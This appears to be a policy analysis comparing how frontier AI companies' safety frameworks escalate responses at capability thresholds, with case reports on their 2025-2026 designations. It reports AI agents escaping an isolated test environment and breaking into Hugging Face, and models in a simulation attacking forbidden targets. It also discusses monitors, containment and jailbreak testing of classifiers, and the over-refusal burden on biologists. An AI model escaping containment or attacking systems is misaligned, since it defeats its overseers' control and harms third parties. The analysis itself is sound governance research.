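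OpenAI requires the least early response for self-improvement. At High, it requires only security controls, and it lists no further step until AI research is fully automated. One version of the Critical trigger would also come late. If a company has to observe research running at five times its 2024 speed for four months, it will have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the trigger is met. OpenAI partly solves this with an earlier indicator, an AI research scientist better than any human, but it doesn't say how it would recognise one.

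### How a halt would end

Read literally, the framework's table allows development to resume once OpenAI has "specified" the necessary safeguards. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that a Critical model needs effective safeguards during development, so writing them down wouldn't be enough. But the framework contains no Critical standard, and its appendix gives examples only for High.

OpenAI would therefore have to write the standard while the halt was costing it money, like a bank choosing its own minimum capital ratio after its capital had run low. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without its advice. The board can reverse his decision, but it doesn't have to approve a restart in advance.

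The framework has some softer steps. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on the safeguards before it makes a formal decision. A model that it expects to reach Critical also needs extra protection during development. The advisory group is to favour measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". These provisions suggest OpenAI wants a gradual response, but they don't define its steps. OpenAI could have specified, for example, that a model forecast to reach Critical within six months would get weekly tests, a shorter access list, and a cap on additional training compute.

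### When a rival goes first

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements in a field if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released, with weaker safeguards, a model that has High or Critical abilities in that field. It must judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

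This makes some sense, because if anyone can already get weapons advice from another company's model, blocking the same advice in ChatGPT prevents less harm. But the requirement to stay ahead of the competitor is weak. Suppose OpenAI normally requires 80 points of protection and the competitor provides 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective. That leaves the condition about overall risk to prevent such a drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The worse the competitor's safeguards, the easier it is to argue that one more poorly protected model makes little difference.

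The clause also covers Critical abilities, so another developer's careless release could make it easier for OpenAI to end a halt. A US bank's minimum capital ratio, by contrast, stays the same however weak its competitors are.

Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even without this clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The conditions about public acknowledgement and keeping stronger safeguards than the competitor don't apply to that judgment. However, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders may still learn about the competitors' influence.

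### The promised rewrite

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, which would have been the natural time to write the missing standard. But OpenAI was still using the April 2025 thresholds when it placed Astra at Critical in September 2026.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to require new monitoring for some work with any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and weaker model than Astra. The 2025 text has no intermediate step of this kind.

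OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by 18 November 2026. In May, it released a separate document with a similar name, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), gives the best idea of where the rewrite may be heading. It describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In the first stage, the model has no live internet access, and OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. Access widens as evidence of good behaviour accumulates.

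These stages form a graduated rule based on access instead of ability. A model that fails a review can stay at its current stage while the company fixes the problem, which is a much smaller loss than abandoning it. However, OpenAI describes this as its current practice and doesn't set fixed pass marks. It says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so even that review is optional.

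### Google DeepMind's earlier steps

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds of ability at which a model without safeguards could add to the risk of severe harm. The newest version listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* web page is 3.1, from April 2026. That version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), uses RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each threshold.

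| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives attackers with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional severe harm | 2+ |
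| Acceleration of AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind created level 2+ by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's level 2. The extra measures might include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and exercises that simulate attacks by skilled hackers. A year earlier, by contrast, Anthropic had excluded many insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers.

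Google DeepMind openly considers the drawbacks of security. It recommends only security level 2+ for cyberattack risks, partly because stronger protection would slow innovation and partly because defenders could use AI too. At the automation threshold, it accepts that level 4 may be expensive but says the whole industry must adopt it. This approach keeps the early responses manageable, but it is unclear what the company would do at the highest threshold if its competitors refused to adopt level 4.

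Below these thresholds, version 3.1 introduced two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weaker help with weapons. The other covers a model with enough situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight that the company can't rule out it seriously undermining human control. Google DeepMind (2025) had already said it designed the framework to address risks in proportion to their severity.

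Google DeepMind's requirements increase with the level. At a tracked level, the company assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, it also needs a safety case, a written argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept this argument before the company releases the model. For models that could automate AI research, the same applies before risky internal uses, such as letting the model build Google's own security systems. To develop a model further, the company only has to judge that the model's weights are secure enough.

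### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level, to warn the company that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, the company investigates how close the model is to the level and draws up a response plan.

Suppose models gain 10 points on a cyberattack test between assessments, and the critical level is 80. An alert threshold at 70 then gives enough warning. If progress doubles to 20 points, a model at 69 sets off no alert and reaches 89, above the critical level, by the next assessment. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust the threshold if progress speeds up, which is the right remedy as long as somebody notices the acceleration in time.

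After an alert, the company can also raise the alert threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. A company needs some way to deal with false alarms, but this arrangement lets the staff who investigate an alert also change the threshold that triggered it. A published record of each alert and adjustment would help outsiders judge whether the changes were justified.

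Google DeepMind leaves most of the response plan's content open. It expects the plan to include the safeguards described elsewhere in the framework, but it may choose the particular measures only when a model reaches the level. It argues that nobody can predict which safeguards will suit models more advanced than today's. That is a fair reason not to list software tools years ahead, but the company could still set a deadline for the plan, or name the work it will suspend until the plan is ready.

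### A recommendation with exits

Google DeepMind's recommended security levels aren't binding. The company can decide that its security is adequate, for example because it matches other companies' security for similar models, or that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI's clause about rivals requires it to be more protective than the competitor and to announce the change. Google DeepMind only has to match its competitors, and it doesn't promise to announce that it is relying on the comparison.

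Google DeepMind's current framework, version 3.1, never says that the company will halt development. The first version, from May 2024, came closer. It said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold, or take additional measures such as more precise tests. Version 3.1 says that further development is acceptable if security is adequate. This suggests that development shouldn't continue otherwise, but Google DeepMind doesn't say who would stop it, or for how long.

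The framework also does not name the internal body that accepts the safety case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but calls the new section on governance thin. It points out that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to anyone else. For levels that are serious enough, Google DeepMind aims to inform governments when a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, which would at least involve someone outside the company.

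### Zones and tiers

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a framework with three coloured zones. In the green zone, developers can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. If the model crosses the yellow line, an early warning, they strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, which marks an intolerable danger, they suspend development, deployment or both.

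The design resembles OpenAI's, with restrictions in the middle and a stop at the end. Its advantage is that the yellow line is explicitly a warning about the red one, so a developer whose model crosses it knows to prepare. When the laboratory tested recent models that month, it found none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and it couldn't rule out that most were also there for biological and chemical risks. If a warning applies to most models on the market, it needs a response that companies can sustain for years. Companies that sell to the public or give their models away may not be able to sustain controlled access.

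The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, lets each company choose its own risk tiers but sets conditions for them. A company that signs the code must define tiers for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what models can do, and at least one must be higher than any the company's model has reached. The company must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will pass the highest tier it has reached so far.

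This resembles Anthropic's old promise to define each level one step ahead. The outline can be general, so a company might write only that it would "strengthen access controls". But the company still has to think about its next response before the trigger is met, and the EU's AI Office can ask questions about the outline. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

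If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, a company that has signed the code must deal with it before going ahead. The code mentions adding safeguards, restricting access, withholding or withdrawing a model, and repeating the assessment. Some of these measures go further than ordinary precautions but stop short of a halt. The company decides which risks are acceptable, but must justify its criteria.

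Different companies' levels are hard to compare. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to novices, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to attackers with low or medium resources, so both companies can report that a model has reached their biological threshold and mean different things. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to lay the groundwork for a common standard. Their report, *Risk Tiers*, concluded that a complete standard would need more work.

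### What companies say about halting

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve companies describe who is accountable for their policy and how they will update it. METR treats commitments to halt deployment separately from commitments to halt development. A company that halts only deployment can still use the model internally.

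Meta's framework of February 2025 set separate risk levels for halting release and halting development. At High, Meta would not release the model and would limit access to a core research team. At Critical, it would stop development, but only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk enough for the planned release. If a competitor's model could already do the same, Meta's might not count as Critical. OpenAI considers competitors at a later step, when it decides how to respond to the risk.

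In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. The pause is for when milder measures fail, much as the heaviest penalty in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid is for companies that don't respond to lighter ones. The weakness is that Microsoft decides when its safeguards have failed.

Magic, a small company that builds programming models, took a more concrete approach by setting a score on a programming test as an early trigger. If its models passed that score before Magic had adequate tests for dangerous abilities, the company would halt model development until those tests were ready. This commitment is relatively easy to keep because the company knows what it has to build and can start early.

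### The frameworks against the three tests

| Framework and level | Is the response specified? | Is it affordable? | Jump from the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Security mostly; misuse safeguards left to the advisory group and chief executive | Yes | Moderate: release may have to wait |
| OpenAI, Critical | **Only response is to stop**, apart from policy work in biology; no standard for restarting | Doubtful if the halt is long | Very large |
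| Google DeepMind, alert threshold | Investigation and a plan; content left to staff | Yes | Small |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Risk assessment; standard left to an internal body | Yes | Small |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Safety case and recommended security; an internal body judges both | Mostly; level 4 security doubtful for one company alone | Moderate, but large for automated research |
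| Shanghai framework, yellow zone | Stronger safeguards and controlled release, in general terms | Usually | Moderate |
| Shanghai framework, red zone | **Only response is to stop** development, deployment or both | Doubtful | Large |
| Meta (2025), High | No release; access for a core team | Yes, though revenue suffers | Large for the product, small for research |
| Meta (2025), Critical | **Only response is to stop** development | Doubtful | Large |
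| EU code, unacceptable risk | Lists options; the company chooses and must justify itself | Depends on the option | Depends on the company's tiers |

These ratings are rough. Google DeepMind does well on affordability partly because it can choose lighter security than it recommends. OpenAI and Meta have the largest jumps partly because they were willing to write down a drastic response.

### Twelve frameworks scored

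In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The researchers published each company's score on every criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons, so readers can check their judgments.

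The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The low scores are therefore partly a matter of choice, since at least one company had already adopted each of these practices. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices added up to 75 percent and the median was 20. Some governance measures, such as assigning somebody to challenge the chief executive's decisions, don't depend on scientific progress.

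Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing pauses and other major actions. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without saying in advance what those would be. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. No company scored as high as 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

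The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and the presence of a commitment more than its quality. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and one of them, Siméon Campos, had led the earlier proposal on which they based their criteria. Other experts might choose different criteria. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Finally, a company can raise its score with a precise promise that it later breaks, as Anthropic's 2023 policy would have shown if a pause trigger had been met.

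Stelling and colleagues note that California law now allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If delaying a model costs its developer $10 million a day, the maximum fine for one violation is less than the cost of two and a half hours' delay. The law penalises companies for breaking promises that they word themselves, which gives them a reason to word them vaguely. The EU code counters this by requiring measurable tiers, but only for companies that sign it, and Meta has refused.

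## Case reports: what companies did when models reached the lower levels

Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had to act on their written commitments, because their models have reached the lower triggers in their frameworks or come so close that the companies could not rule it out. Each company reports that it carried out the response its framework required. The companies could mostly afford these responses because they had built much of what they needed in advance and could keep selling their models with the safeguards in place.

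### Anthropic turns on ASL-3

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged that the model was far enough below the weapons threshold to stay at ASL-2. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and its successors seemed likely to come close to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections even if it hadn't established that they were necessary. It released that model, Claude Opus 4, with those protections on 22 May.

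Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic still couldn't tell whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make a weapon. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, had improved less and stayed at ASL-2.

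Under Anthropic's policy, an inconclusive result counted as a crossed threshold, so the company could either apply ASL-3 or hold the model back while it kept testing. It applied ASL-3 and called the decision a precaution, which makes it sound more voluntary than it was. In its announcement, Anthropic said it might remove the protections if later tests were reassuring.

The new protection against misuse consisted mainly of classifiers that monitored conversations in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered up to $26,000 to people who found a way around them. It reported more than 100 new security controls. Of its employees, 5.2 percent worked in security and related roles, just within the 5 to 10 percent it had forecast.

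One less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief copying them at 100 megabytes a second would need less than three hours. A limit of one megabyte a second would extend that to more than 11 days, and somebody would probably notice in that time. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary.

Anthropic had started before those three months, which would have been very little time to build all this from nothing. It had written the first version of ASL-3 in September 2023 and published its main safeguard before Sonnet 3.7 came out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented the filters on 3 February as a way to release models that had passed the weapons threshold. An early prototype had resisted more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and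 used too much computing power to be practical. The company therefore knew about these problems, and had started to reduce them, before it had to use the filters.

Anthropic also had some control over how demanding the response would be. The standard required the company to make its models "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon, and rejects stricter readings that would bring "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits".

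The classifiers in use were smaller than the ones that 339 people had attacked in a public challenge, and Anthropic had set them a lower target for false alarms. The company acknowledged that they might therefore be easier to beat. This trade-off is sensible for a business, and no filter stops everything. But because the standard described a result, Anthropic could make it easier to meet by deciding what result was good enough, as it had done eight days earlier by narrowing which insiders the standard covered.

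### OpenAI's first High designation

OpenAI made its own first designation eight weeks later, when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The system can browse the web and run code for a user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High anyway.

The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It was no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version thought it could help users considerably, especially those with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set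 a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI said it acted because its previous models had already been on the edge of High, and because several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold even if each looked minor. A company that compares each model only with the previous one could postpone its response indefinitely.

Before release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and put two monitors on all of the agent's traffic. The first flags conversations about biology, and the second, a slower reasoning model, determines whether the user can see the answer. The company also banned users who sought help with biological weapons. It said this work built on more than a year of preparation.

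The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven general attack methods that worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI reported that it had fixed all seven. FAR.AI, a non-profit, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses. It judged the agent more resistant to attack than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring.

According to the online analysis *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, OpenAI argued for the first time with ChatGPT Agent that a system was safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological risks, praised the precautionary decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI took the same precautionary approach to the reasoning version of GPT-5, which followed in August.

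### High for cybersecurity

OpenAI had a firmer trigger for cyberattacks. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that the company uses as early indicators. The model must solve professional-level hacking puzzles in the first, find and exploit known kinds of flaw in web applications in the second, and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network in the third. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first to pass the thresholds on all three.

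OpenAI considered passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated network, for instance, has no defenders who might notice an intruder. OpenAI couldn't rule out a High rating, so it applied the safeguards, including monitoring and restricted access to the most sensitive uses. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also offered developers $10 million in credits for defensive work.

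OpenAI already had part of this response in place. In December it had released the preceding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which it judged very capable in cybersecurity but below High. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Codex model, adds trusted access program for cyber defense* reported that OpenAI still gave verified security experts access to a version with looser filters. Seven weeks later, OpenAI could therefore tighten the rules for everyone else without shutting those experts out.

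### A Google DeepMind alert

In 2025, Google DeepMind's tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had met the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but not the higher Critical Capability Level. DeepMind thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months. Its framework called for a response plan, and the company reported that it was testing more often and had sped up its work on safeguards. The model stayed on the market. Gemini 3 Pro also met the alert threshold that November without reaching the critical level.

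Google DeepMind's response is the closest any of the companies has come to the early steps of a graduated rule. It put little burden on the company and prepared for a heavier response that might soon be due. But Google DeepMind didn't publish a new testing interval or a date for finishing the safeguards. Its description would fit a change from testing every six months to testing every five, or every three.

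### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic has published the most useful figures on affordability. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the first published version of its filters with the latest.

| Measure | First published version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points higher | 0.05% of requests |
| Refusals per million requests | 3,800 more | 500 |

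The saving in computing comes mostly from checking in two stages. A probe that needs very little computing monitors patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes. If something looks suspicious, the probe passes the conversation to a separate classifier, which needs more computing but runs on only about 5.5 percent of traffic. Anthropic also found the new system harder to beat than the old one.

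The 87 percent fall in refusals that Anthropic announced makes the improvement look larger than it is. It is measured from an earlier increase of 0.38 percentage points, which amounted to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic said at the time that this increase was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for the more recent system that the new one was meant to improve on. Compared with that system, refusals fell by about a third, from 730 to 500 per million.

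Cunningham and colleagues also tested an intermediate design that refused only 360 requests per million but used about eight times as much computing as the final one. The latest figures come from a December 2025 trial in which the system assessed real traffic alongside the existing safeguards. All the researchers work at Anthropic, though *Constitutional Classifiers++* was accepted for ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

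Even the older filters cost less than holding a model back. Suppose a model brings in $150 million a month and costs $100 million to run. Filters that add 23.7 percent to the running costs reduce the monthly profit from $50 million to $26.3 million, and filters that add 1 percent reduce it to $49 million. If the company doesn't release the model, it loses the whole $50 million. Once a policy forbids selling a model without filters, a company with working filters has a strong financial reason to use them.

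### Biologists and security researchers

An average refusal rate is a poor measure of how often models refuse the people most likely to be refused. If 10,000 of a million requests come from biologists, and all 500 refusals fall on them, the average rate is 0.05 percent but the rate for biologists is 5 percent. The companies haven't published refusal rates for biologists or security researchers.

OpenAI's test results suggest that these users bear much of the burden. About 35 percent of the answers its second monitor flagged in a test were safe. The test used deliberately difficult cases, so the share in ordinary use could be quite different. OpenAI said it preferred to catch as many dangerous answers as possible and would sometimes block safe ones. False alarms from the first monitor matter less to users, because it only sends a conversation on for closer inspection.

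The refusals OpenAI intends may be a bigger burden than the accidental ones. It trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, practical help with biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Such help can include methods for growing or modifying a virus, which a vaccine researcher may need. At launch, OpenAI was still building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers, so biologists could not yet apply for them.

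Anthropic could exempt customers from some of its filters when ASL-3 began. It checked each organisation's legitimacy, security and record of following the rules by hand, and limited exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with. A large drug company can meet those conditions more easily than a new laboratory or a graduate student. Looser checks would allow more researchers to get exemptions, but would also make it easier for an attacker to pose as a researcher.

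Security researchers got a milder response. Under OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* guidance, a suspicious request to GPT-5.3-Codex may be rerouted to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, instead of being refused. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic. Verified users can avoid the rerouting, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an invitation-only programme for teams that need even more permissive models. Rerouting is a small step because a programmer flagged by mistake can usually still finish the job.

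### Between the two biological thresholds

The companies' 2026 system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, mostly place the strongest models above the first biological threshold and below the second. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for biology and applied the same safeguards it had used for the rest of the GPT-5 family. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026 and concluded that the model didn't need ASL-4. In April it judged that Claude Mythos Preview needed safeguards against helping people make known weapons, but had not reached the threshold for new ones.

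These decisions changed very little about the safeguards. Engineering improvements made the filters cheaper and harder to bypass, but these weren't a response to a model reaching another threshold. The thresholds are far apart, so a model just below the upper one gets much the same prescribed response as a model just above the lower one, just as WHO's alert level for Ebola stayed the same while confirmed cases multiplied. The companies would benefit from an intermediate step, perhaps wider filters or stricter checks on exempt customers.

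### Reports on sabotage

At its AI R&D-4 threshold, for models that could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic called for a written case about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, in addition to ASL-3 security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it expected its next models to come close to this threshold. It promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5.

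Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February. The model passed most of Anthropic's automated tests, so they no longer helped much, and the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. It still published the sabotage report within days and put the risk at very low but not negligible.

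The judgment of sixteen employees at the company that wants to release a model is a weak basis for a decision like this, even if they know the model's abilities better than anyone else. Publishing the report anyway was a reasonable response. It took staff time but caused no delay, since ASL-3 security was already in place. Anthropic had also written a pilot report on Opus 4 in 2025, which METR reviewed.

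### A restriction that no level required

Anthropic imposed its heaviest restriction in this period outside its system of levels. In April 2026, it decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a group of large technology and security companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said in the model's system card that the decision didn't stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets no threshold for cyberattacks.

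This counts against the view that companies do only what their policies make them do. Anthropic gave up sales to most of its customers, at least for a time, which is a much larger sacrifice than running a filter. It also benefited in some ways, including publicity, closer ties with some very large customers, and less need for computing capacity. But because Anthropic hadn't written down its response beforehand, nobody outside the company could have predicted it, and there was no rule for what would have to change before Anthropic could widen access.

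### Why the companies acted

Anthropic and OpenAI could respond on the day of release because they had begun work months or years earlier, when their models were getting close to these levels. That preparation seems to explain their speed better than the ease of adding safeguards does, since the early classifiers added 23.7 percent computing overhead and the security controls took a lot of work. The companies also had a commercial reason to act, because the safeguards made it possible to sell the model. This helps, since companies are more likely to follow a rule when doing so is also good business.

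However, readiness may also have influenced when the companies announced that they had reached a level. Once its safeguards work, a company can be cautious about a threshold without delaying a release. If the safeguards had been six months from completion, caution over the same ambiguous test results would have delayed the release by six months, and the company would have been more tempted to call the model safe. No company in these episodes publicly declared that a model had reached a level and then left it unreleased for months while it built the safeguards, so the episodes provide little evidence about how a company behaves when it isn't ready.

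Nearly all the evidence also comes from the companies. They chose most of the tests, published redacted versions of their reports, and described most of the outside testers' findings themselves. A decision that a model falls just short of a threshold is especially hard to check. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach the High threshold because it wasn't consistent enough. On the benchmark the company associates with consistency, that model succeeded in 87 percent of attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex in 90 percent, a difference of about three attempts in 102. Other evidence may have shown a clearer difference between the two models, but the people who weighed it were OpenAI's leadership and its own advisory group.

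## Case reports: OpenAI's highest level and the training pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI came close to Critical, the top level of its Preparedness Framework, before it had the safeguards ready. Its rule refers to a Critical standard that OpenAI had never written. The company was also still repairing its research systems after AI agents it was testing escaped an isolated environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped part of its work on the new model, Astra, and continued the rest. Less than four weeks later it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough.

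### From "cannot rule out" to release

After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work with its model Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began to monitor Astra's reasoning wherever the model could act through other software.

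On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, and on 3 September it began to release the model. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

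The evidence for the designation came from benchmarks and expert-led testing. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In the expert-led work, it also got through the defences of a browser and an operating system. One version of the Critical threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems, but OpenAI's announcement describes only a few. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, but it doesn't seem to have been looking for a reason to rate the model High instead.

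### Did development halt?

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework calls for it to halt development. The framework also requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans", so OpenAI cannot avoid the rule by keeping a model in-house. OpenAI did not halt Astra's development at any point in August but, by its own account, delayed parts of it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework's word is "halt".

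OpenAI can argue that it followed the wording of its framework. On 7 August it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and the framework requires only extra protection during development for a model that may be approaching that level. When OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical, it also judged the safeguards sufficient for release, so on paper the duty to stop began and ended on the same day.

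But OpenAI controlled when the decision came. It had applied the full High-level response to both ChatGPT agent in 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 because it couldn't rule out that they had reached that level. If it had done the same for Astra, the halt would have started on 7 August and lasted up to 25 days. Instead, it responded to a similar degree of doubt with a partial pause. OpenAI was more cautious about the trigger when the response was easy to carry out than when it was painful.

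OpenAI also restarted its largest training run four days before announcing the designation. It intended that run for future versions of Astra, so the run was probably among the work most likely to make the model more capable. The company says it first put new safety and security requirements in place. It has not said whether its leaders already believed on 28 August that Astra was Critical.

This is like a bank waiting to write off a bad loan until it has raised new capital. A bank supervisor might hesitate to call it forbearance, because OpenAI had not yet declared that the model had met the trigger.

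### A standard and a verdict on the same day

OpenAI eventually published something like a Critical standard, in stages. On 7 and 18 August it described the security part: stronger isolation for risky work, barriers designed so that a single failure wouldn't open a route to the internet, and constant testing of those barriers. On 1 September it added that the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to attack well-defended systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own.

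Outsiders could not use those sentences to check whether the safeguards pass, because OpenAI did not define "robustly" or "rapidly" numerically. OpenAI also announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders had no chance to dispute the standard before the company applied it.

In test results released by OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Other filters would have to catch the requests the models did not refuse. In a simulation based on the July incident, with the usual safeguards switched off, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. These are big improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a model that behaves well in a simulation of the last incident could still cause a different one.

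One of the August rules was much more precise. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule sets a deadline, specifies what to do when the evidence is unclear, and stops one activity instead of the whole programme. OpenAI could have written it years earlier as a step between High and Critical.

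### What the incident caused and what the threshold caused

OpenAI was responding to two events at once, and news reports often treated them as one. Readers can use its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September to tell which event most of the responses addressed.

| Response | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Immediate stop on research runs in which top models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
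| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models as capable as Sol or more so | Apparently the incident |
| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | Critical threshold |
| Pause of Astra work that did not meet the strictest security rules | Critical threshold |
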